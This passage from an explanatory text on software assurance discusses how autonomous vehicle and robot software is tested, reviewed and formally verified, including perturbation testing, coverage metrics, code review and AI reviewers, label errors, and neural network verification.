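Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They altered recorded camera images and laser scans with 72 effects, including blur, raindrops and missing laser points, at several strengths. They compared each system's output on the altered recording with its output on the original, so nobody had to label the correct answers.

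Such a comparison misses errors that occur in both runs, and the tester must judge when the right answer should change. Light fog should not change the detector's boxes, but if the fog is thick enough to hide a person completely, a missing box is not the detector's error. Realistic effects can also be slow to compute. Two of the snow effects for laser scans averaged 22 and 36 seconds per scan, far too slow for a moving car, so the team also wrote a faster approximation.

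### Line coverage and neuron coverage

For ordinary code, testers often measure line coverage, the share of lines that ran at least once during testing. If a planner has a rule for ambulances and no test triggers it, the coverage report shows that those lines never ran. A neural network's code is generic arithmetic, so processing one photograph of an empty street can run nearly all of it. Line coverage could therefore approach 100% even if no test image contains a pedestrian.

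The 2017 testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as covered once a test input pushes its output above a threshold. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), such measures are based on the idea that internal states that ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany mistakes on unusual inputs. Later versions measure coverage over sections of each neuron's output range or over groups of neurons.

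The comparison with code is weak, however. A programmer can read an unexecuted line about ambulances and write a test for it, but can't tell from a neuron that no test has activated which images to add. Even full coverage would mean only that each neuron had been active at least once, perhaps on images that the network got wrong.

More elaborate measures created new problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading successor from 2023, Neural Coverage (NLC), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. NLC measures how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, it is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, so the larger set scores lower even though it includes every test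 in the smaller one.

NLC's creators dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests run first, the tester keeps all four and ends with a score of 62.5. If they run last, the tester drops them and ends with 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to tell when it has tested enough. Kim and colleagues still consider it useful for guiding a program that generates varied tests.

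*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends research on these measures to language models. For a vehicle, measuring coverage of the inputs seems more useful, because engineers can understand the gaps. If the data contain no wheelchair users in rain, they can collect more images. Input Domain Coverage, a method that Kim and colleagues describe, automates a version of this by learning the main ways inputs vary and checking which combinations the tests include. It correlated strongly with finding faults.

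### The same score, different driving

Even on well-chosen data, a score can leave out differences that affect how the vehicle behaves. Suppose two detectors each process 1,000 frames of a pedestrian at 20 frames a second, and each misses the person in 20 frames. Both score 98%. The first detector's misses are scattered, so the car reacts at most one frame, or 0.05 seconds, late. The second detector's misses are consecutive, so the car fails to detect the person for a full second and, at 12 m/s, travels 12 metres in that time.

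As in the earlier stopping example, the car needs 12 metres to stop once it starts braking. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead just as the misses begin, the car stops after 12.6 metres when the misses are scattered. If the misses are consecutive, it has only 3 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the person at about 37 km/h.

Consecutive frames look almost the same, so whatever hides a person in one frame is likely to hide them in the next. Long runs of misses are therefore more likely than if each frame had an independent 2% risk of a miss, in which case 20 misses in a row would practically never happen. A better component test would also limit the longest run of misses. Shahbeigi and colleagues set a similar limit for lane markings, on how many frames in a row the position estimate could be badly wrong.

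Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco compared component test results with real driving. They applied the same effects first to recordings and then to the live sensors of a Volkswagen as it drove down a 450-metre street at 20 km/h. One of the two systems they tested was a neural network that steered using camera images. The other was modular and detected obstacles without learning, by grouping nearby points in laser scans.

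For the camera network, the steering error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the street, where 1 would mean that both ranked the image effects identically. None of the five worst cases on recordings was among the five worst on the street. Simulated raindrops changed the steering a lot on recordings, but the car completed its route even with the drops at full strength. A filter that keeps mainly fine detail caused an average error on recordings only an eighth as large, but with the filter at full strength, the car hit something near the end of the route.

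The laser system's results on recordings matched its failures on the street even less well, with a correlation of 0.40 between lost detections and failures. One kind of noise left 96% of detections intact, but the car failed at all three strengths of that noise. Randomly removing laser points left only 74% intact, yet the car did not fail. Each setting has only one recorded outcome, so chance may explain some of these mismatches.

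The team also saw the problem from the example with two detectors. In successful drives, the laser system detected nearby cars in at least 94% of cases, but during the street tests it briefly stopped detecting some cars. The team thinks that even short gaps could cause a collision, and that repeated ones could keep the planner from settling on a path. This obstacle detection was hand-written, so the mismatch between component scores and driving performance isn't limited to learned components.

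Many component errors don't make the whole system fail. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025, *MoDitector*) ran a driving system called Pylot in simulation and introduced errors into one module at a time. Prediction errors of 0.1 metres led to a system failure in about 1% of cases, and errors of 1 metre in 45%. Planning errors led to failure in 3% of cases at 0.1 metres and 31% at 0.5 metres. Even the largest perception errors they tried led to failure in only 19% of cases.

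Testing only the whole system isn't a good substitute for unit and integration tests, because it often doesn't show which part to fix. In the MoDitector study, two existing tools searched for failures for six hours per starting scenario. 47 of the 98 failures that one tool found, and 190 of the other's 265, could not be traced to a single module. MoDitector searches for situations in which one chosen module makes errors while the rest work correctly. It found 217 such failures, compared with 79 for the best alternative.

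### A better part can make the system worse

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested several predictors with two planners. The simple planner considers only the most likely future for each road user, while the other keeps backup plans for several possible futures. Each combination drove through 50 simulated scenes taken from real traffic, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. The table shows some of the results. Prediction error is the average distance between the best of six forecasts and the real path, measured on separate test data.

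| Predictor | Prediction error | Collisions with simple planner | Collisions with backup plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the recorded future | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 14% | 8% |

Replacing the predictor MTR with its smaller and slightly less accurate version reduced collisions with one planner and increased them with the other. A component test of the predictor couldn't have shown this, because the effect depends on how the planner uses the forecasts. The simple planner avoided no more collisions with perfect forecasts than with MTR's, which suggests that many of its collisions had causes other than forecasting errors.

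The test was small enough that each collision adds two percentage points to the collision rate. But the planners' overall driving scores, which also count progress and comfort, show the same pattern. MTR and AutoBot had the same prediction error, yet the simple planner scored 0.70 out of 1 with MTR and 0.59 with AutoBot. AutoBot's forecasts changed about twice as much from one moment to the next, and Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this forced the planner to keep changing its plan. AutoBot was also somewhat less accurate in the simulated scenes themselves, so the changing forecasts may not explain the whole difference.

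An end-to-end system's plans can even be closer to the human driver's path when it drives worse. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from a model called VaVAM were a median of 1.2 metres from the human driver's path in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in drives it completed. Adjusting its plans by only centimetres relative to the human route raised its closed-loop score by 16.5 points. Checking recorded plans for collisions is also unreliable. Across the eight systems that Wang and colleagues compared, the collision part of the replay score had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop performance, while the progress part had a correlation of 0.83.

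### Retraining and conversion

The predictors in that experiment were different networks, but retraining can cause the same trouble. Suppose the delivery vehicle's developers retrain its detector, and it now finds more people but places its boxes less steadily. A box that moves by 10 centimetres between frames may still count as correct in the detector's own test, but at 20 frames a second that movement makes a person standing still appear to walk at 2 m/s. The predictor can reduce the error by averaging over several frames, but its developers trained it on the old detector's steadier boxes. It may now forecast that people at the kerb will step into the road, causing the vehicle to brake for no reason.

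The predictor's code hasn't changed, and it still passes its own tests, which use the old detector's boxes. To catch the fault, engineers have to run the new detector and the old predictor together. They can also compare the new boxes with the old ones for size, steadiness, confidence and delay before connecting the new detector to the predictor. If these properties have shifted, the engineers may need to retrain the predictor, then test the planner with its new forecasts.

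A better overall score can also hide a detector's new mistakes. Suppose the old detector missed 50 of 1,000 test pedestrians. The new one finds 30 of those but misses 10 people whom the old one found. Total misses fall from 50 to 30, despite these 10 regressions. If all 10 are children, the team probably shouldn't release the new detector. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions case by case.

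Retraining doesn't always cause such losses. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco retrained their steering network on a mixture of original and altered images, then tried both versions on the street with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, low sun and a wet road. The old version failed 11 of 12 drives, and the new one completed all 12. The new version also followed the normal route slightly more accurately when the images were undisturbed. This suggests that metamorphic tests can supply useful training data, although all the drives took place on the street where the team had collected the original training images.

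Converting a network to run on the vehicle's computer can also change its output, as one engineer at a driving company reported. If developers store each parameter with 8 bits, which allows only 256 values, rounding errors pass through many layers. If the original network gave a pedestrian a confidence of 0.503 and the converted one gives 0.498, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will no longer report that person. A conversion tool might also resize images differently or swap the red and blue channels.

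The simplest test is to run the original and converted networks on the same images and compare their outputs frame by frame, because the averages may be nearly equal even if the converted network misses a few people for many frames in a row. The test needs to include the code that prepares the images and run the converted network on the vehicle's own computer.

That computer may also be too slow. At 20 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, but Bouzidi and colleagues found that MTR took an average of 60 milliseconds per forecast on a server's graphics processor, and a vehicle's computer may well be slower. The smaller MTR-Mini took 37 milliseconds, so shrinking a network can prevent this integration fault while risking another.

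### What real code contains

Open-source robot code contains far fewer unit and integration tests than the 2019 survey of mostly space and aviation developers might suggest. In *Beyond the Control Equations*, Chur, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) inspected 184 controllers, the programs that turn a desired movement into motor commands, in 141 ROS projects. They found signs of simulation in 78 projects, unit tests in 18 and integration tests in 7. They found no sign of testing in 51 projects.

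The team counted any project that contained the files to start a simulator as using simulation, so 78 may be too high. Only one project had predefined test paths for repeated use, and none had an explicit oracle. Developers seem to have mostly judged the simulated robot by watching it. They may also have tested real robots without leaving any record in the code.

The existing unit tests were mostly basic. One checked that the software had loaded the wheel radius and other settings correctly. None tested how a controller behaves over time, which is its main purpose. To test this, engineers could command a wheel to turn at a certain speed, run a simple model of the motor for five seconds, and check that the wheel reaches that speed without overshooting much. They could then repeat the test with irregular delays between steps, because the theory behind many controllers assumes the steps are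 evenly spaced. Only one of the 184 controllers used reinforcement learning, so the difficulty of testing learned components doesn't explain the lack of tests.

Researchers have not paid much attention to these tests either. *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a review of 247 papers, classed 43 under simulation-based testing, 7 under integration tests and 3 under unit tests. Companies may well do more of it, since few open-source projects face the same demands as a carmaker or an aircraft manufacturer.

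Bug records show what unit and integration tests could catch. Chen, Huai and colleagues classified 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware. Path planning accounted for 22.9% of the fixes, data flow for 13.6%, configuration for 7.3%, and module connections for 6.5%. Module connections made up 12.4% of the fixes in Apollo but 4.6% in Autoware. Both figures are probably too low, because the study included only fixes that changed a single file, and a fault between two modules often requires changes in both.

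Fixes to the interpretation of sensor data (2.3%) and to prediction (0.9%) were rare. Learned parts may fail more often than these percentages indicate, because developers who respond to missed pedestrians by collecting images and retraining may never record a bug or change a line of code.

Even in systems built around a learned model, hand-written code causes many bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an end-to-end driver-assistance system. The largest group, 31%, concerned the interface with different car models, and another 26% concerned planning and control. Ordinary unit and integration tests are suited to catching many of these bugs.

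Unit and integration tests can catch a bug only if they create the conditions that trigger it. *Avis* (2021) reviewed 394 bug reports for ArduPilot and PX4 and kept 215 that concerned flight software and were clear enough to classify. Some of these bugs appeared under default settings, but others required a sensor failure or an unusual configuration. A test suite that always supplies working sensors would miss the bugs that depend on a sensor fault, however many lines of code it covers.

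## What can a human reviewer see?

Manual reviewers, unlike testers, can find a fault without creating the conditions that trigger it. A drone's test suite may never cut off the satellite signal, but someone who reads the navigation code can notice that it has no instructions for what to do when the signal is lost.

### From inspection meetings to online comments

A formal review is called an inspection. Michael Fagan of IBM published the first measurements of inspection in 1976, and teams still use his six steps. A document's authors plan the inspection and choose reviewers, then explain the document to them. Each reviewer reads it alone and notes problems. The group then meets to go through the document and compile a single list. The authors correct the document, and the reviewers check that the corrections solve the problems they raised.

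Most teams now use a lighter process called modern code review. A developer submits a change, one or two colleagues comment on it through an online tool, and the developer revises it until they approve. Teams seem to lose little by dropping the review meeting. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) cites several studies in which meetings did not help reviewers find more defects, and only one in which they did. *Modern Code Review* analysed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google and found that the median change is 24 lines long and most changes have a single reviewer.

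Reviewers often check code against a coding standard, a list of rules that prohibit risky constructions. MISRA C, which is common in the car industry, forbids functions that call themselves, because they can use up a small computer's memory. Software tools can check many such rules, which leaves reviewers more time to check whether the code does the right thing, since a planner that follows every rule can still calculate the wrong clearance.

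### How much do reviewers find?

In the best-known figures, which come from an IBM system that Fagan studied half a century ago, inspection found far more defects than unit testing. Inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code and unit tests found 8, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). Inspection accounted for 82% of all the defects found. However, these figures cover only one system, and if inspection came first, the tests could not have found the faults that reviewers had already removed.

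A controlled experiment avoids that problem because the researchers know how many faults there are. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers to review the programs. Developers working without AI help found a median of 50% of the problems in a program. The team chose programs that needed no specialist knowledge, and none was longer than 528 lines, so reviewers of a vehicle's software might well find a smaller share.

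Most of the problems that reviewers report don't affect what the software does. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews. About 75% were problems such as confusing names and duplicated code, which make software harder to understand and change. Beller and colleagues found the same three-to-one split in more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two open-source projects. Making code easier to understand and change is valuable in a vehicle that its developers will update for years, but only about a quarter of the findings concern faults that could make the vehicle behave wrongly.

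Reviewers also pay uneven attention. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last. Rahman and colleagues also examined 330,343 changes to open-source projects and found that each additional file in a change lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7%, so ten more files cut those odds by about 60%. Files with more comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later. A long discussion is therefore poor evidence that a file is correct, though the comments may still have been useful, because reviewers may comment most on the riskiest code.

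### Reading the delivery vehicle

Much of the delivery vehicle's software is ordinary code. A reviewer might notice that the planner measures clearance to the centre of a pedestrian's box instead of its edge, so the vehicle passes closer than its requirements allow. The reviewer might also notice that the code connecting the detector to the predictor labels each box with the time the network finished instead of the time the camera took the picture. If the network takes 50 milliseconds, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 42 centimetres before it finishes, and the predictor puts the person in the wrong place.

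A reviewer can also read the training script, which may contain faults that corrupt the tests. For example, if the script divides camera frames at random between training and testing, two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart can end up in different sets. The detector is then tested largely on people who also appear in its training images. Its score will be excellent, and more tests on the same images won't expose the fault, but a reviewer can find it in a single line of the script. Thresholds deserve review too. If someone has raised the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 to stop unnecessary braking, a reviewer can ask how many more pedestrians it now misses.

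A reviewer can't find errors by reading trained weights. A detector might have 30 million of them, and a reviewer can't tell whether a weight of 0.0173 should have been 0.0171. Comparing versions doesn't help either, because retraining can change nearly all of the weights, whereas a reviewer can read every line of a 24-line change to the planner. In an end-to-end system, weights replace the planner too, which leaves even less code for people to review.

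### What to read in place of the weights

People can still review the material that went into the detector and the results it produced. The table gives an invented example of a fault for each kind of material.

| Material | Fault a reviewer could find | How it would otherwise pass |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Nobody required the vehicle to detect a person lying on the road | Engineers derive tests from requirements, so no test includes one |
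| Operational design domain | "Daylight" doesn't settle whether dusk counts | Developers test at noon, but the operator makes deliveries at dusk |
| Labelling instructions | They don't cover people pushing bicycles | Annotators disagree in the training and test labels alike, and the average score barely changes |
| Samples of data and labels | Annotators left out people half hidden by vans | The detector learns to ignore them, and the test counts this as correct |
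| Evaluation reports | Developers chose the threshold that gave the best score on the test images | The score meets its target on those images but not on new ones |
| Failure logs | Engineers dismissed 12 late detections at one junction as unrelated | Each one is within the permitted miss rate |

One research team has formally inspected two of these for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator and uses a learned component to recognise pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how SMIRK's developers used Fagan's steps to inspect the system requirements and the specification of the training and test data. Reviewers who worked in automotive research and development each read the documents from an assigned point of view, and the group met two weeks later to compare findings.

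The team also used the reviewers' separate lists to estimate how many problems were still to be found, using capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 problems, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, or 40%. If that reviewer finds 40% of all problems, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. Together the two have found 14, so about 6 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. It will not properly count problems that nobody in the room has the knowledge to notice.

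A careful reader could also find a possible conflict between two of SMIRK's published requirements. One requires the learned component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and another requires it to reject false detections that don't resemble its training data. If the training data contain no wheelchair users, a component that meets the second requirement could reject a real wheelchair user as unlike that data, which would violate the first.

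Another question is whether the requirements assume a driver. SMIRK's hazard analysis treats a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. The delivery vehicle has no driver, so if its developers copied SMIRK's requirements, they would inherit a false assumption that tests might not reveal. Such borrowing is normal, and SMIRK's team adapted most of its requirements from an earlier pedestrian detector.

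### Why perception requirements are hard to write

Reviewers need something to compare a detector or its data with, and companies struggle to provide it. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in seven group sessions. The practitioners came from three vehicle manufacturers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry.

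Requirements were often impossible to meet as written. One engineer at a supplier received abstract demands from customers, such as "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", and had to break them down into feasible requirements for each component. Others did not know how to measure the variety of a data set. One asked how to tell whether the data covered enough different children, as well as enough children. Without such a measure, a reviewer can object that a data set looks too uniform but can't show that it fails a requirement.

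Requirements for labels were just as unclear. One interviewee explained that the exact edge of a bounding box mattered less than consistency, because hundreds of annotators interpreted the same instructions differently and gave the same type of object different classes in different images. Some instructions did not say whether annotators who were unsure should guess or mark the object as unclear. Companies may also limit the time per image, for example to 20 seconds, which reduces quality. Interviewees could not work out from the vehicle's requirements how precise the labels had to be, because they had no clear definition of success for the finished model.

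At a later workshop, 25 people from industry voted on which problems mattered most. Inconsistent annotation came first among the annotation problems with five of 31 votes (16%), while the next problems received four each. The ranking is therefore weak, although the interviews give good reasons why consistency is difficult. For a master's thesis, *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022) interviewed ten experts and found similar gaps, including vague design domains and no guidelines for choosing training data. Two of the researchers behind the earlier interviews supervised the thesis, so it is not fully independent support.

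These gaps affect both reviewers and testers, but reviewers can act on them sooner. A tester needs a finished detector and a pass mark, while a reviewer can read the labelling instructions before annotation starts and ask how to label a person on a scooter.

### Mistakes in published labels

Widely used driving data sets contain many labelling errors. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had several people relabel four public image data sets, two of them of driving scenes. This increased the number of labelled objects in KITTI, a standard driving data set, by 60%. That figure exaggerates the problem, because many of the new objects are tiny or lie in areas that the original annotators deliberately excluded. Among objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new annotators largely agreed, the missing ones amounted to 2.4% of the original labels,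 and 5.5% of those labels had badly placed boxes. In Cityscapes, the other driving data set, the corresponding figures were 3.6% and 2.1%.

Correcting the labels changed detectors' scores but mostly left their ranking the same, so a team that only wants to choose the better of two detectors can tolerate some label errors. A team that requires its detector to find 98% of pedestrians has a margin of only 2%, about the same as the share of missing labels. If a person in the test data has no label, a detector that finds the person has its detection counted as a false alarm, and one that misses the person gets no penalty.

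Some errors are hard to see even when a reviewer looks straight at them. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) studied boxes that annotators had fitted tightly around the points in laser scans. A scan takes about a tenth of a second, during which a car at motorway speed moves 3 metres. The laser had often recorded an object's points slightly before or after the time given for its box, so some boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the object's true position. A reviewer looking only at the picture would see a tight fit, and would have to compare the times to find the error.

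Checking every label by hand is rarely practical, so reviewers check samples, which works well for common errors. If 2% of images contain a labelling error, a random sample of 150 images has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if annotators mislabel only wheelchair users, who appear in one image in 5,000, a sample of that size has only about a 3% chance of including any of those errors. Reviewers therefore need to check rare groups separately.

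Software can also direct reviewers to suspicious labels. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 driving scenes published by the ride-hailing company Lyft, including a missing label for a motorcycle close to the recording vehicle. The paper's tool ranked possible errors, and in every scene with errors, at least one of its top ten suggestions was real. Penquitt and colleagues, however, found that current error-detection methods do well on artificial mistakes but had trouble finding real ones without many false alarms.

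### Cheap and early, but limited

Review takes less labor than many physical tests. The 72 reviews in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues averaged just over 40 minutes, whereas one day of track tests in California took eight people. Review can also start before the system can run. If someone notices that the requirements omit people lying on the road, the team can add them before it pays for images and labels. No measure of test coverage would reveal that omission, because these measures cover only requirements, code or scenarios that already exist.

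The effort of reviewing rises quickly with the amount of material, though. A developer can carefully read a 24-line change but not a million labelled images, and attention drops long before the millionth image. Reviewers also have trouble foreseeing what several parts will do together. Bouzidi and colleagues tested several predictors, including MTR and the less accurate MTR-Mini. Someone who had read the evaluation reports for these two would probably have recommended MTR for both planners, and would have been wrong about one of them.

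### AI as reviewer and author

AI tools could ease the problem of scale, and developers already use them to write and review code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 changes that developers made with the coding tool Claude Code and found that they tended to use it for documentation, tests and restructuring code. If the same model writes a function and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so a separate review becomes more important.

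AI reviewers have had mixed results, in tests on general software and small chip designs rather than vehicles or robots. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of known software defects, the best AI reviewers caught about a third. Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects, so a team that judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which used chip designs no longer than 134 lines, AI reviewers rarely missed a bug but often rejected correct designs. The difference may be due to task size, since a short, self-contained module leaves less to overlook.

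False alarms are common in daily use too. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analysed developers' replies to 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, often because the comment was wrong, redundant or out of scope. But they replied to only about 9% of the tool's comments, and may have acted on others without replying. The data end in September 2025, so they don't show how current models perform.

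AI comments also influence where people look. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a GPT-4 review that identified 42% of the planted problems on average. These developers still found a median of 50%, the same as those without the review, because they concentrated on the places the AI had marked. They reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. A stronger model would identify more of the problems at the start, but the researchers suggest showing people the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review.

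Stronger models may still miss bugs that violate unwritten requirements. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI models reviewed short functions with one planted bug each. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the code contained any hint of the rule it broke. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a different concern and judged the function correct, because the code was sound and nothing stated which method it should use. A human reviewer who didn't know the convention would have had no more information than the AI reviewer did.

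## What can automated analysis prove?

Automated analysis depends on stated rules as much as human review does, because software can't prove that a system obeys a rule nobody has written down. Once engineers state a rule precisely, analysis software can check every case the rule covers, including cases no tester would think of.

Static analysis examines source code, and model checking explores every sequence of events a design allows. Neural network verification calculates what a trained network can output over a range of inputs, so it is the only one of the three that deals with learned behaviour.

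### Code and hand-written logic

Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner estimates the time to a collision by dividing the gap to a cyclist by the closing speed. If both move at the same speed, the code divides by zero. A tester is unlikely to hit that case by chance. A static analyser works out which values each variable can take, finds that the closing speed can range from −10 to 10 m/s, and warns that the division may fail.

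A static analyser is sound if it never misses a fault of the kind it checks for. The drawback of soundness is false alarms, which *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) lists as the main weakness of sound static analysis. For example, if a fault could occur only when two speeds are equal, and another function has already ruled that out, an analyser that can't follow the connection will still give a warning. Many everyday tools therefore give up soundness to reduce the number of warnings. Static analysis can show that a pedestrian detector's code never reads past the end of an array, but the same proof would hold for a detector that missed every pedestrian.

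A model checker works on a simplified description of a system's states and events. Suppose a vehicle has a parcel door, and its hand-written supervisor lets it drive off only when a sensor reports the door closed. The model checker tries every order of events and finds a dangerous one. A customer enters a code, and the supervisor sends the command to open the door. An order to leave arrives before the door moves. The sensor still reports the door closed, so the vehicle drives off and the door opens in traffic.

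A road test would reveal this fault only if the order arrived within a fraction of a second. The developers can make the supervisor wait while an opening command is pending, then run the model checker again to prove that no sequence of events leads to the fault. UPPAAL and PRISM, the tools that respondents to the 2019 survey mentioned, do this kind of checking. The proof covers the model, so it is weak evidence about the vehicle if the real code behaves differently.

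The computation needed for model checking also grows quickly with the size of the system. A system of ten parts with ten states each has 10 billion possible combinations. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives this "state space explosion" as the reason formal methods are hard to scale.

### A network small enough to check by hand

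To verify a neural network *f*, engineers choose a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of safe outputs, then use a verifier to check whether *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. The verifier either proves that it does, finds an input for which it doesn't (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
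- y = h1 − h2

ReLU is a common neuron function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x1 ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, x2 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and safety requires y to be at least 0.7.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x1 − x2 between 0.3 and 0.7. These values are all positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The method's lower bound on y is then 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and its upper bound is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Because 0.6 is below 0.7, the method can't prove the property.

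The property is nevertheless true. Both ReLUs pass on their inputs unchanged, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval result is sound because it contains every possible output, but loose. Its lower limit of 0.6 combines x1 = 0.9 in the first neuron with x1 = 1.1 in the second, and x1 can't have both values at once.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. If x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.0, the sum is at least 1.3 and the difference at most 0.6, so y is at least 0.7. If x1 lies between 1.0 and 1.1, the sum is at least 1.4 and the difference at most 0.7, so y is at least 0.7. The two halves cover the whole range, which completes the proof.

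A stricter requirement needs more pieces.

| Equal pieces of the x1 range | Lower limit on y that intervals can prove |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.79 |

The choice of which input to split also matters. Splitting the range of x2 at 0.5, and then any number of further times, leaves the overall lower limit at 0.6 because the looseness comes from x1. With five inputs, halving every range once gives 32 pieces. A small colour image of 32 by 56 pixels has 5,376 input values, and halving each range once would give a number of pieces more than 1,600 digits long.

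Better verifiers carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. In this example they would find y = 2 × x2 without splitting anything. This is harder when the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, because a different formula applies in each case. A verifier can enclose both formulas between straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat looser again, or it can treat the cases separately. Fifty such neurons have about a million billion combinations of cases. Good verifiers rule out most of these in large groups, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network.

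### Collision avoidance for drones

The best-known verified networks come from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that looks up its advice in very large tables. Researchers trained 45 small networks as a prototype replacement that would use far less memory. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a sharp left turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

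In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, along with ten properties for these networks. Under one property, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. *X* and *Y* are easy to write because every input and output has a clear meaning.

The networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 186 queries that check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three verifiers settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

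Not all of those 47 violations mean that a drone would hit something. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower, and a network that violates it may only cause an unnecessary turn.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A network can produce an advisory that is reasonable at that moment but still brings two aircraft together over the next ten seconds. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the network together with the aircraft's motion, a method called closed-loop reachability analysis. They start with a set of possible positions and speeds, find every advisory the network could produce for that set, and use the equations of motion to calculate which states are possible one step later. They then repeat the calculation from the new set.

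*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that issues vertical advisories. It has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and gives the pilot a new advisory every second. In the test, the aircraft is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it and must stay more than 100 feet above the intruder for ten steps. How firmly the pilot follows an advisory can vary, so the teams analysed a medium response and one that takes the aircraft closer to the intruder at each step.

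| Initial descent | Medium response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Violation |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |

Two verifiers, CORA and CROWN-Reach, produced every result in this table, each taking less than half a second per case. At an initial descent of 22.5 ft/s, the same networks pass or fail depending on how firmly the pilot responds, so the analysis has to include the motion.

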